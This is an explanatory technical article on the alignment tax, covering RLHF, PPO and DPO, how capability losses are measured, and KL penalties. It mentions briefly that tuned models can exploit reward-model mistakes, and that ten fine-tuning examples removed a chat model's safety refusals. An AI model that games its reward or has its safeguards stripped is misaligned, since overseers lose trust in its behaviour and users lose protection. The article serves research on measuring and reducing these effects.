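# Techniques for Reducing the Alignment Tax During Preference Tuning

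## What preference tuning is and how it can cost a model its abilities

Preference tuning is a late stage of training in which developers adjust a language model to produce the responses people prefer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and writes by drawing from those probabilities. Tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute the probabilities. The tuned model is usually more helpful and less likely to assist with something dangerous. But its other abilities depend on the same weights, so after tuning it may translate less well, or return a paragraph where a program needs one word. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax.

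### The stages of training

Nearly all of a model's skills come from pretraining, in which developers train it to predict the next token in a large amount of text from web pages, books and code. This produces the pretrained model, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$, where $\theta$ stands for all its weights. The pretrained model predicts text well but is a poor assistant. For example, it may follow a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

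Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on human-written demonstrations of good responses, using the same next-token objective as pretraining. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports using about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, OpenAI's version of GPT-3 for following instructions. The resulting model is the starting checkpoint, $\theta_0$.

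Preference tuning turns $\theta_0$ into the tuned model, $\theta$. It uses people's rankings of several responses to the same prompt, rather than demonstrations. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that predicts how much people would like a given response. RLHF uses 100 million to 10 billion tokens and far fewer steps than pretraining, according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026). It still has a large effect on behaviour. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers preferred the outputs of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (weights) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

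Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the classic algorithm for RLHF. The model generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the update raises the probability of responses that scored better than expected and lowers that of the others. "Proximal" refers to a limit on how far a single update may shift those probabilities. The limit is measured from the model just before each update, so a long run can still end far from $\theta_0$.

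Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. It trains on pairs, each with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ to the same prompt $x$, and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w)-h(y_l)\,]\big),\qquad h(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen reference model (usually a copy of $\theta_0$), and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A smaller $\beta$ lets the model drift further before the loss flattens out. The loss depends only on the gap between the two terms, so training can lower it by raising the probability of the preferred response or by lowering that of the rejected one. In Yuan's (2026) experiment on a 4-billion-parameter model, reported in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*,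 lowering the rejected response's probability accounted for more than 96 percent of the gap, even though Yuan had added a retention term to the loss to keep the preferred response's probability up.

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) used rejection sampling fine-tuning. They sampled several responses to each prompt from the current model, scored them with a reward model, fine-tuned the model on the best response to each prompt, and repeated the process with the new model. Like PPO, this method trains the model on text it has just produced (on-policy data), whereas DPO usually uses a fixed dataset, often with responses from another model.

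### Defining the tax

For a benchmark score $\Phi$, the alignment tax is

$$T(\theta)=\Phi(\theta_0)-\Phi(\theta).$$

A positive value is a loss. The hard part is choosing the baseline model. Lin and colleagues measure from $\theta_0$, the model after SFT. *SAVeR²* (2026) similarly measures reasoning models from the model just before safety training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures from $\theta_{\text{pre}}$, the pretrained model. If a model scores 60 after pretraining, 52 after SFT and 50 after DPO, the tax is 2 points measured from the SFT model and 10 measured from the pretrained model. Preference tuning caused only 2 of those 10 points.

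*Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025) uses "alignment tax" more narrowly, only for the forgetting of pretrained abilities in the first round of alignment. It treats later rounds on an already aligned model as a conflict between alignment goals. By that definition, several recent experiments on ready-made chat models do not measure an alignment tax. A looser definition is more practical, allowing any checkpoint as the baseline as long as the person reporting the tax names it.

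The tax also differs between skills and changes during training. When Lin and colleagues tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, translation and reading comprehension kept falling as the reward rose. Common-sense question answering improved at first and then dropped, so testing only that skill early in the run would have shown a gain.

### The early evidence on model size

The idea entered the language-model literature with *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), by Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic. They raised the worry that aligned models might be weaker than raw ones and tested it on models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They used a long prompt of fourteen example conversations with a polite, accurate assistant, which they also distilled into the weights, but did no preference tuning. On two Python coding tests, the prompt hurt the smaller models but helped those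 with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every size, though changes in the test's formatting moved them by far more. They warned that heavier interventions might weaken models more.

A few months later, Ouyang and colleagues applied the term to actual preference tuning, using it to describe InstructGPT's losses on public benchmarks. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) then reported the result that shaped opinion for years, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They ran RLHF on models across the same range of sizes and averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks. Small models lost accuracy, which the researchers called a severe tax. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved when the prompt included no worked examples and stayed level when it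 included some. The researchers' answer to whether alignment training compromises the capabilities of large models was "an almost-categorical no".

The paper qualifies these results in its footnotes. The human feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the training data suited the large models better than the small ones. The multiple-choice format also tended to raise large models' scores and lower those of small models. And there was no SFT stage, so the comparison is with the raw pretrained model, which a model with a little instruction training can easily beat.

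### Larger models and reasoning models since 2025

The loss still occurs, and model size predicts it only weakly. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) summarizes the published record as showing that the alignment tax shrinks with scale within the model families studied, but it relies on the two Anthropic papers for this, and newer measurements are mixed.

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 30 released models, question by question, with the checkpoints they were trained from. Forgetting was low to moderate and mostly decreased with model size, including in models trained to reason at length before answering. Losses were largest on questions about culture and factual knowledge. When instruction-tuned models were trained on large amounts of data to become reasoning models, no single factor, including size,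 explained the losses. Each comparison covers a whole set of training steps, so the results only roughly bound how much preference tuning contributes to forgetting.

Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of DPO separately in *CapTrack*. They took seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, and gave each the same further training on legal or medical data. DPO reduced the models' capabilities by 2.4 to 2.7 percent on average, compared with 12.7 percent for supervised instruction tuning. This is a second reason to measure from $\theta_0$, because if the baseline is from before SFT, damage done by SFT may be counted against preference tuning. Model size had no consistent effect overall. Losses in mathematics were largest in the small and medium models, which agrees with Harmon and colleagues. Losses in languages other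 than English, however, were unrelated to size and were about 9 percent under DPO in the affected families.

Two other papers give conflicting evidence on whether the tax shrinks as models grow. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) reports that it does within the OLMo and Gemma families, but the paper measures the probability that models assign to stories by human writers, which is quite different from a benchmark score. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) increased the strength of alignment in two models of nearly equal size. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 82.2 to 65.5 percent, while Llama-3.1-8B fell only from 57.0 to 54.7. Differences that large between families obscure any smooth trend with size.

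The most alarming figures come from reasoning models. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used supervised training to tune a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,000 examples of safe behaviour. When the examples were curt refusals, the model's average accuracy on three mathematics and science benchmarks fell from 63.4 to 32.5 percent, below the 40.8 percent it scored before it was trained to reason. When the examples included reasoning that led to a safe answer, accuracy fell to 56.3 percent, but the model still gave harmful answers to 31 percent of harmful questions, compared with under 1 percent after training on curt refusals. These results show how easily a short round of tuning can damage reasoning, but because the training was supervised, they leave open how much damage PPO or DPO would do.

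The choice of data seems to matter more here than the parameter count. A second 32-billion-parameter model lost only 1 point on the science benchmark with the reasoned examples. Huang and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the examples having come from a closely related model. The effect of length is also disputed. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work in which shorter reasoning traces gave the better balance. None of these newer experiments used a model with more than 80 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may behave differently.

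### Why a score falls

A lower score can mean that training has overwritten weights on which an old skill depended. Sun and colleagues give the mechanism in one line of calculus. Let $g_{\text{new}}$ be the gradient of the new objective, the direction in which its loss rises fastest, and $g_{\text{old}}$ the gradient of the loss on some older skill. Training takes a small step of size $\eta$ against $g_{\text{new}}$, and to a first approximation the old loss becomes

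$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta-\eta g_{\text{new}})\approx L_{\text{old}}(\theta)-\eta\,\langle g_{\text{old}},g_{\text{new}}\rangle.$$

A step that helps the new objective hurts the old skill if the inner product is negative and leaves it intact if the product is zero. An ordinary preference loss contains no term for the old skill, so nothing in it keeps the product from going negative. Sun and colleagues list badly calibrated refusals and the sensitivity of benchmarks among the other sources of the tax.

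Sometimes a model keeps a skill but stops using it by default. Harmon and colleagues cite earlier work by Kotha and others, which found that fine-tuning skews a model's inference about which task it faces but leaves the ability in place. Harmon and colleagues saw something similar in models specialised for code, which might answer a question about a US president and then go on to write a program. A few worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem, which would be unlikely if the knowledge were lost. Preference tuning can cause the same kind of shift. Early in their project, Bai and colleagues had models that told users to seek therapy at any sign of displeasure. Recovery can also be quick. In the Llama models of Thede and colleagues, instruction following fell 13.5 percent after supervised tuning and was within 1.7 percent of its old level after one pass of DPO. This suggests that the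 skill was hidden rather than destroyed, although the 126,000 preference examples could also have taught it again.

A model's score can also fall because the scorer rejects correct answers. Yuan tuned a model with DPO and tested it on extracting facts from company filings. Partway through training, exact string matching put accuracy at 61.6 percent, which looks like a large loss of ability. Most of the apparent errors were differences such as "Item 1" versus "1", and accuracy was 98.8 percent once the scorer treated those as equal. Harmon and colleagues found models that replied with a number where the test required the letter of an option.

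A change of format can be more than a measurement error. In another of Yuan's tasks, the model had to answer with just one of five labels so that software could route a query. An invalid label is a failure for whoever runs that software, even if the model can still classify the query correctly. Most of the preference data rewarded long analytical answers, and accuracy on the labels fell by 30 points under the lenient scorer as well. Invalid labels spiked and then receded during training, while valid but wrong ones kept increasing. This is one author's study of one small model with synthetic preferences, but it shows that formatting failures and wrong choices can both lower a single score.

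CapTrack divides its tests along roughly these lines, into what a model can do, what it does by default and how it carries out instructions. Telling the causes apart requires separate tests. This is worth doing before choosing a remedy, because changing the training won't fix a faulty scorer.

### Where each remedy acts

Before training, developers can drop preference pairs that are likely to do damage. During training, a KL penalty in the reward or the loss discourages the model at every update from moving its output probabilities away from the reference model's; DPO has a version of this penalty built in through $\beta$. PPO-ptx mixes pretraining gradients into PPO by adding a next-token loss on ordinary pretraining text at every update. Replay adds a sample of earlier data to the new preference data when the training code assembles a batch for DPO or rejection sampling. Restricted updates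 either freeze most of the weights for the whole run or remove the harmful part of each gradient before the weights are updated. Repeated merging interrupts training at intervals to move the weights part of the way back toward an earlier checkpoint. After training, weight averaging blends $\theta_0$ and $\theta$, parameter by parameter, in a proportion that the developer can choose after seeing the scores.

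## Measuring the loss

To measure an alignment tax, a developer chooses an earlier checkpoint as the baseline, picks benchmarks that the preference data does not cover, repeats the training with several random seeds, and plots capability against reward over the whole run. Each of these choices can change the measured loss, and the choice of checkpoint can turn it into a gain.

### Choosing the baseline

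Comparing the tuned model with the pretrained model also measures the effects of SFT. A remedy applied during preference tuning did not cause those effects, so tests of it should use the checkpoint where preference tuning starts, $\theta_0$, as the baseline.

Lin and colleagues followed this rule. They produced $\theta_0$ by training OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, for one pass on ShareGPT. ShareGPT is a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. They then tuned $\theta_0$ on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, in which people had compared pairs of assistant responses. But before running PPO, they fine-tuned the model for one more pass on the preferred responses to make PPO more stable, so a loss measured from $\theta_0$ includes any effect of that pass.

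Saving the baseline slightly too late can hide part of a loss or make it look like a gain. Yuan tuned Qwen3.5-4B for 180 steps of DPO and saved a checkpoint at step 20. Accuracy on the routing task was 93.8 percent at the start, 85.2 percent at step 20 and 63.6 percent at the end. That is a loss of 30 points from the start but less than 22 from step 20. On a test of JSON tool calls, accuracy fell from 98.8 percent to an average of 91.9 at step 20, then rose to 95.2 by the end, which is a loss of 3.5 points from the start but a gain of 3.4 from step 20.

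The two checkpoints also need the same prompts, decoding settings and numerical precision. Yuan trained and tested the model with its weights compressed to 4 bits. With the same trained adapters on the uncompressed base model, the margin between preferred and rejected responses, which DPO tries to widen, was about 3 instead of 7. Comparing a 4-bit tuned model with a 16-bit baseline therefore mixes the effects of compression and tuning.

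### Choosing the benchmarks

A benchmark that resembles the preference data mostly measures what the model learned from tuning. The alignment tax shows up on other tasks, so the tests should cover skills that the developer wants to keep but that the preference pairs don't involve.

Lin and colleagues used seven public benchmarks in three groups. For common sense, they measured accuracy on ARC Easy, ARC Challenge, PIQA and RACE, although RACE consists of reading comprehension questions from school exams. For reading comprehension, they used SQuAD and DROP with the F1 score, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. F1 falls when a model adds words to a correct answer, so part of a drop in reading comprehension may come from a wordier style. For translation, they used French-to-English sentences from WMT 2014 with the BLEU score, which counts short word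 sequences shared with a reference translation.

Yuan's tests were narrower, and all of them concerned company filings. There were 549 preference pairs for training, of two kinds. In 378 of them, a long analytical answer of about 200 words was the preferred response, and the rejected one was a shortened version without its numbers, dates and section references. The other 171 paired a correct tool call with the same call to the wrong tool. Yuan then tested three tasks with 160 items each:

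- extraction, in which the model reads a passage and returns the company's ticker symbol, the section and the filing date;
- JSON tool calls, in which it names a tool and fills in the arguments;
- routing, in which it returns one of five labels and nothing else.

Only the tool calls had counterparts in the preference data. Routing and extraction had none, yet routing lost 30 points and extraction about half a point, so a lack of coverage alone doesn't predict damage. Yuan tentatively suggests that routing lost more than extraction because its bare labels differed most in format from the long answers that dominated the preferred responses. That fits the results, but three tasks are too few to distinguish it from other explanations.

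One of those other explanations is overlap in content between the training and test data. Yuan checked that no test prompt appeared word for word in the training data, but at least 81 of the 160 extraction items concerned a company and a section that also appeared in some preference pair. The model may have kept its extraction ability partly because the preference data kept exposing it to the same companies. An exact-match check is worth running, but it doesn't detect this kind of overlap.

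The baseline score also needs to leave room for both gains and losses. Before DPO, Yuan's model got 158 of the 160 tool calls right, so at most two items could improve and almost any change had to be a loss. A model that always returned the same routing label would score 20 percent, so if $\theta_0$ had started near that level, the test could hardly have registered a loss.

### Scoring the answers

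To separate changes of format from wrong answers, Yuan's scorer sorted each output into one of four classes, in this order:

1. The output breaks the required format, for example because it is not valid JSON or does not begin with one of the five labels.
2. It matches the correct answer exactly.
3. It matches after canonicalisation, a set of rules that reduces different spellings of the same answer to one form.
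4. It is in a valid format but wrong.

The second and third classes count as correct, which raised the extraction accuracy measured partway through training from 61.6 to 98.8 percent. In one run, 69 of the 72 apparent failures were correct answers that wrote the section name differently from the answer key. The share of extraction answers with the altered form fell from 37 percent to 9 percent by the end of training.

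Canonicalisation can be abused, since a developer who adds rules after seeing the results can excuse almost any error. Yuan found the problem in a pilot run, wrote the rule in response and finalised it before the main runs. Reporting the strict score next to the lenient one is also sensible, because the gap between them measures the change in format.

Length limits can produce a similar error. Yuan allowed 16 tokens for a routing answer, and the longest valid label took six, so a correct label at the start of an output always fit. When a model may write an explanation before its answer, a limit that was long enough for $\theta_0$ can cut off a wordier tuned model before it reaches the answer.

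Reading the remaining errors is worth the time. Across Yuan's eight runs, the model got 45 tool-call answers wrong that $\theta_0$ had got right. The ticker symbol was wrong in 35 of these and the tool was wrong in seven. Only three broke the format, so constraining the output to valid JSON would have fixed almost none of them.

### Repeating the run

A random seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. Yuan trained eight times from the same $\theta_0$ with different seeds and measured the final checkpoint of each run. The table gives accuracy in percent and changes in percentage points.

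| Task | Before DPO | After DPO | Average change | Smallest to largest loss among runs | 90% interval over runs | 90% interval over items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 | +2.50 to −3.75 | −2.07 to +0.98 | −1.80 to +0.86 |
| JSON tool calls | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 | −1.88 to −6.25 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 |
| Routing | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 | −16.87 to −45.00 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 |

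With a single run, Yuan could have reported a routing loss of either 17 or 45 points. On extraction, one run showed a gain and another a loss of nearly 4 points. Variation this large between runs could easily reverse the ranking of two remedies.

Lin and colleagues ran PPO with three seeds and kept the best models. This is reasonable for someone who wants a good model, since PPO often collapsed in their experiments, but it means their PPO results describe a successful run rather than a typical one.

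The two intervals in the table deal with different kinds of luck. The interval over runs estimates how much the average would vary if Yuan trained again and used the same questions. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average change and $s$ the standard deviation of the changes in the eight runs, the interval is

$$\bar\Delta \pm 1.895\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{8}},$$

where 1.895 is the value from the $t$ distribution for eight runs. For extraction, $s$ was 2.28 points, which gives a half-width of 1.53.

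The interval over items estimates how much the result depends on which items happened to be in the test. To compute it, Yuan drew 160 items at random from the test, with repeats allowed, and averaged their changes, repeating this 10,000 times. Each draw kept all eight runs' answers to an item together, which matters because the runs tended to fail on the same items. The 45 lost tool calls fell on 17 items, and five of those accounted for 28 of the losses. Eight runs on 160 items therefore provide much less information than 1,280 independent answers would, and a test with a few more items prone to such failures could have shown a larger loss.

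### Showing that a skill survived

A finding of "no significant difference" in a score after tuning is weak evidence of a low tax, though many reports rely on it. An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that nothing changed, and a small or noisy experiment will rarely provide enough evidence to reject it.

Suppose a model scores 80 percent on a 160-question benchmark both before and after tuning. If the two scores are treated as independent samples, the 90 percent interval for the change runs from about −7 to +7 points. The change is not significant, but the data are also compatible with a real loss of 6 points. Comparing the answers question by question narrows the interval, as does adding questions. Without the question-by-question comparison, ruling out a loss of 5 points would take about 350 questions, even if the two scores were identical.

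Equivalence testing reverses the starting assumption. Let $\Delta$ be the score after tuning minus the score before, so that a loss is negative. The developer first chooses the largest change that would be tolerable, $\delta$. The hypotheses are then

$$H_0: |\Delta|\ge\delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad H_1: |\Delta|<\delta.$$

The null hypothesis of the equivalence test is a change of at least $\delta$ in either direction. Two one-sided tests, each with a 5 percent risk of error, check whether the data rule out a loss of $\delta$ or more and a gain of $\delta$ or more. Both succeed exactly when the whole 90 percent confidence interval for $\Delta$ lies between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$. An experiment with too much noise or too little data gives a wide interval and fails.

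Yuan set the margin $\delta$ at 5 points, or 8 of the 160 items. To pass, a task needed both of its intervals and at least seven of its eight runs to fall within ±5 points. Extraction passed, and both of its intervals would have fit within a margin of even 2.1 points. Routing met none of these requirements.

The tool-call results show why the test needs both intervals. The interval over runs lies inside ±5 but excludes zero, so the loss is real and probably small. The interval over items reaches −5.31, so the data can't exclude a loss of more than 5 points, and equivalence fails. The count of runs was also close. One run fell outside the range, and another was exactly −5.00, which Yuan counted as inside although the plan had no rule for this case.

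Yuan chose the margin of ±5 points by judgement. For software that makes thousands of tool calls a day, a loss of 4 points might be unacceptable, and its developer should set a smaller margin and expect to need more items. Developers should choose the margin before seeing the results. Yuan did so according to a plan written in advance, though the plan's dates come from Yuan's own records, and two of the eight runs repeated the pilot. Excluding those two runs does not change any of the verdicts.

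The verdicts may not extend to other models. Yuan tested one small model and trained it with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. These matrices amounted to 0.034 percent of the parameters and were added to 8 of the 32 layers. Another language model wrote most of the preference pairs, and the preferred responses were easy to tell from the rejected ones. Every run included the retention term, so it is unclear whether the term protected extraction, contributed to the damage in routing or did neither. Training all the weights on subtler human preferences might change the results in either direction.

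### Plotting reward against capability

Every remedy that Lin and colleagues tested reduced both the tax and the reward, which makes single results hard to compare. Suppose one method reaches a reward of 5 with a BLEU score of 30, and another reaches a reward of 4 with a BLEU score of 32. The second has kept more translation ability, but the first might have kept even more if the developer had stopped it at a reward of 4. To find out, developers can run each method at several strengths, plot capability against reward, and compare the curves at equal reward.

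The simplest such curve comes from a single training run. In their main experiment, Lin and colleagues ran ten iterations of rejection sampling fine-tuning, each with 2,048 prompts and 32 responses per prompt, and tested checkpoints along the way. Common-sense accuracy rose before it fell, while translation and reading comprehension fell throughout, so no single stopping point was best for all three skills. In an average over the benchmarks, the early gain in common sense would have masked the losses in the other two.

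To compare remedies, they changed the procedure. They first ran rejection sampling until the reward levelled off and saved the winning responses from the whole run. Then they went back to $\theta_0$ and trained on the saved responses with a remedy added, such as a penalty on changes to the weights. The models trained this way all learned from the same responses, which makes the comparison fairer, but they no longer learned from their own current output, as they would in ordinary use of the method. Averaging the weights of $\theta_0$ and $\theta$ gave a higher curve than nearly all the alternatives.

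Reward needs to be measured as carefully as capability. A tuned model may have learned to exploit the mistakes of the reward model used in training, so scoring it with that same reward model can overstate its quality. In their later tests on 7-billion-parameter models, Lin and colleagues used a separate public preference model, PairRM, and also had GPT-4 judge some of the responses. The choice of reward can also favour one training method over another. In their plots, rejection sampling consistently beat DPO, but they warn that the comparison is unfair because DPO does not directly optimise the plotted reward.

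DPO's own training statistics are a poor substitute for reward. Lin and colleagues chose the DPO checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out preference pairs. That checkpoint came after one full pass through the data, but the reward had been slightly higher after half a pass. The margin that Yuan tracked is also a poor guide. It grew almost entirely because the rejected responses became less probable, which does not necessarily improve the model's own responses.

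Yuan's checkpoints show why a curve needs points in the middle of the run. Average routing accuracy fell to 58.7 percent when the margin reached about 3, then rose to 63.6 percent by the end. That gain came from better formatting, as outputs without a valid label fell from 19.6 to 10.6 percent while valid but wrong labels rose from 21.7 to 25.8 percent. The gain therefore does not suggest that longer training would complete the recovery.

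### Telling a suppressed skill from a lost one

If a loss persists under a fair scorer and across several runs, it is useful to know whether the model has lost the skill or just stopped using it. A better prompt or a little training may restore a skill the model has stopped using, but a lost skill has to be learned again.

The easiest check is few-shot prompting, which means putting a few solved examples in the prompt. The developer gives the same examples to both $\theta_0$ and $\theta$, because examples usually help the baseline too, and measures the tax again. If the gap closes, the tuned model still had the skill but needed examples to elicit it, as happened with some of the code models that Harmon and colleagues tested. If the gap remains, the result is less informative, because a few examples may not be enough to elicit a skill the model still has.

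Brief retraining is a stronger test. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) designed a version that separates remembering from relearning. They trained a model from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on another 20,000 invented people. Within the first 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100 percent to around 10 percent.

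To test which facts the model still stored, researchers retrained checkpoints from throughout training for one pass on questions about half of the original people, then tested them on the other half. The two halves had no facts in common, so retraining could restore the model's ability to answer this kind of question without teaching it the answers on the test. Accuracy recovered to nearly 100 percent for checkpoints from the first 150 steps and to 96 percent at the end of training. Almost all of the apparent forgetting was therefore a loss of access to facts still stored in the weights.

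Zheng and colleagues found a similar effect in safety training. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it a new, unconditionally obedient identity, and its safety score on a set of harmful requests fell from 100 percent to 0. They then trained it on refusals of ten other harmful requests, and the score returned to about 99 percent. Ten examples seem far too few to replace the original safety training, but the score counts only refusals of harmful requests, so a model that had learned to refuse everything would also do well. Testing the model on harmless requests would show whether this had happened.

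The same ambiguity affects most of the skills lost to an alignment tax. The biography test works because a fact about one person can't be inferred from facts about another. But practice on translating some sentences improves a model's translation of others, so a developer who retrains on translation needs a control, such as a model of the same size that never had the skill. If the tuned model recovers in 50 steps and the control takes 5,000 to reach the same level, most of the skill was still there before retraining.

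The probability that a model gives to the correct answer can reveal damage that accuracy doesn't show. Between $\theta_0$ and the final checkpoint, Yuan found that the average probability per token of the correct answer fell to about 86 percent of its original value on extraction, 35 percent on tool calls and 23 percent on routing. Accuracy losses followed the same order but differed in size, with tool calls losing only 3.5 points. On extraction, Yuan also checked answers with the wrong section or the wrong company, and their probability fell further than that of the correct answer in all eight runs. The correct answer had therefore become slightly more likely relative to these wrong ones, even though the model had become less likely to produce any answer in that form.

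A more recent test edits the weights directly. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) on invented facts, and then on new facts whose answers came from a different part of the vocabulary. Recall of the old facts collapsed, partly recovered although the model never saw them again, and then slowly declined. To explain this, they split the change in the model's output scores for each old fact $a$ after $t$ steps into two parts:

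$$z_a(t)-z_a(0)=c(t)+v_a(t).$$

Here $c(t)$ is the average change over all the old facts of the same kind, and $v_a(t)$ is the rest of the change for an individual fact. The shared part pushes every prediction towards the new answers but leaves the differences between the old facts intact. Subtracting $c(t)$ removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. The shared part had therefore caused the collapse by hiding the old facts, while the individual parts were gradually erasing them.

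In a real language model the old facts appear in many different prompts, so there is no simple average to subtract. Palit and colleagues instead edited the weights of OLMo 2 1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters. For each weight matrix, they computed how fine-tuning had changed it, found the single direction that accounted for most of the change (its top singular component) and removed it. This restored most of the old facts, even in an experiment where further training never did. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also removed some of the new facts. But once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version recalled more old facts than the unedited one had when it knew as many new facts.

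Anyone who has both $\theta_0$ and $\theta$ can run this edit without further training. If a score recovers afterwards, the ability it measures was probably suppressed. The evidence so far comes from factual recall in a single pretrained model. DPO and PPO may spread their damage over many directions, in which case removing one direction would recover little.

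## Penalising distance from a reference model

A KL penalty limits how far preference tuning changes a model by lowering the reward as the model moves further from the frozen reference model. It is common in PPO and reduces the alignment tax somewhat. But it compares the models only on the prompts used for tuning, and a strong penalty also stops the model from learning what people prefer.

### The penalised objective

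Training with the penalty maximises

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where $D$ is the collection of tuning prompts, $r$ is the reward model's score and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

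$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

The measure isn't symmetric. It is computed on responses sampled from the tuned model, so the penalty is large when the tuned model often writes things that the reference model would rarely write. The penalty is much less sensitive to responses that the reference model gives but the tuned model has stopped giving, because those no longer appear in the samples.

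### Computing it from sampled responses

Nobody can add up this expectation over every possible response, but PPO generates responses from the current model anyway. The training code runs each one through the reference model as well and compares the probabilities token by token. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the log ratio is a sum:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\log p_t-\log q_t\big),$$

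where $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the probabilities that the tuned model and the reference model give to token $t$, based on the prompt and the tokens before it.

In InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted $\beta$ times each token's penalty term from the reward at that token. The reward model scores the whole response, so they added its score only at the last token.

Suppose the tuned model gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3. The log ratio is 0.69, and with $\beta=0.02$ the penalty lowers the reward by 0.014 points. A response with that ratio at all of its 200 tokens would lose 2.8 points. If the tuned model samples a token to which it gives 0.1 and the reference model gives 0.2, the log ratio is negative and the reward rises by 0.014 points. Individual terms can have either sign, but their average over many samples approaches the KL divergence, which can't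 be negative.

The penalty requires one extra pass through the reference model for each response, plus the memory to hold that model. Lin and colleagues point out that PPO typically keeps four models loaded at once, one of which is the reference model.

### Fixed and adaptive strength

Ouyang and colleagues used a fixed $\beta$ of 0.02 for models of every size. A fixed $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of distance from the reference model but doesn't limit the distance. If the reward is easy to raise, the model can move a long way and still gain more reward than it loses to the penalty. The penalty is also in units of reward, so doubling every reward has the same effect on the trade-off as halving $\beta$. This means that $\beta$ values from two projects can't be compared unless their reward models use the same scale.

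Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, chose a target distance instead and let a controller adjust $\beta$ during training. After each batch it computes the relative error, limits it to 20 percent in either direction, and changes $\beta$ by a tenth of that:

$$e_t=\min\!\Big(0.2,\ \max\!\Big(-0.2,\ \frac{d_t}{d^*}-1\Big)\Big),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=(1+0.1\,e_t)\,\beta_t,$$

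where $d_t$ is the measured KL distance and $d^*$ is the target.

If the target is 10 nats and the measured distance is 15, the controller clips the error from 0.5 to 0.2 and raises $\beta$ by 2 percent. At that rate, $\beta$ doubles in about 35 batches. The controller is useful for comparing runs that use different reward models at a similar distance from the reference. The developer still has to test which distance keeps benchmark scores acceptable, and two runs at the same distance may retain different skills.

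### The best policy under the penalty

For a given $\beta$ it is possible to write down exactly which probabilities maximise the objective. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, use a standard rearrangement that shows this in a few lines. For a single prompt, putting the reward inside the logarithm gives

$$J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right].$$

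The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because its values don't add up to 1. Dividing by their sum $Z$ makes it one:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The objective then becomes

$$J=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z.$$

The last term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is never below zero, so $J$ is highest when $\pi=\pi^*$.

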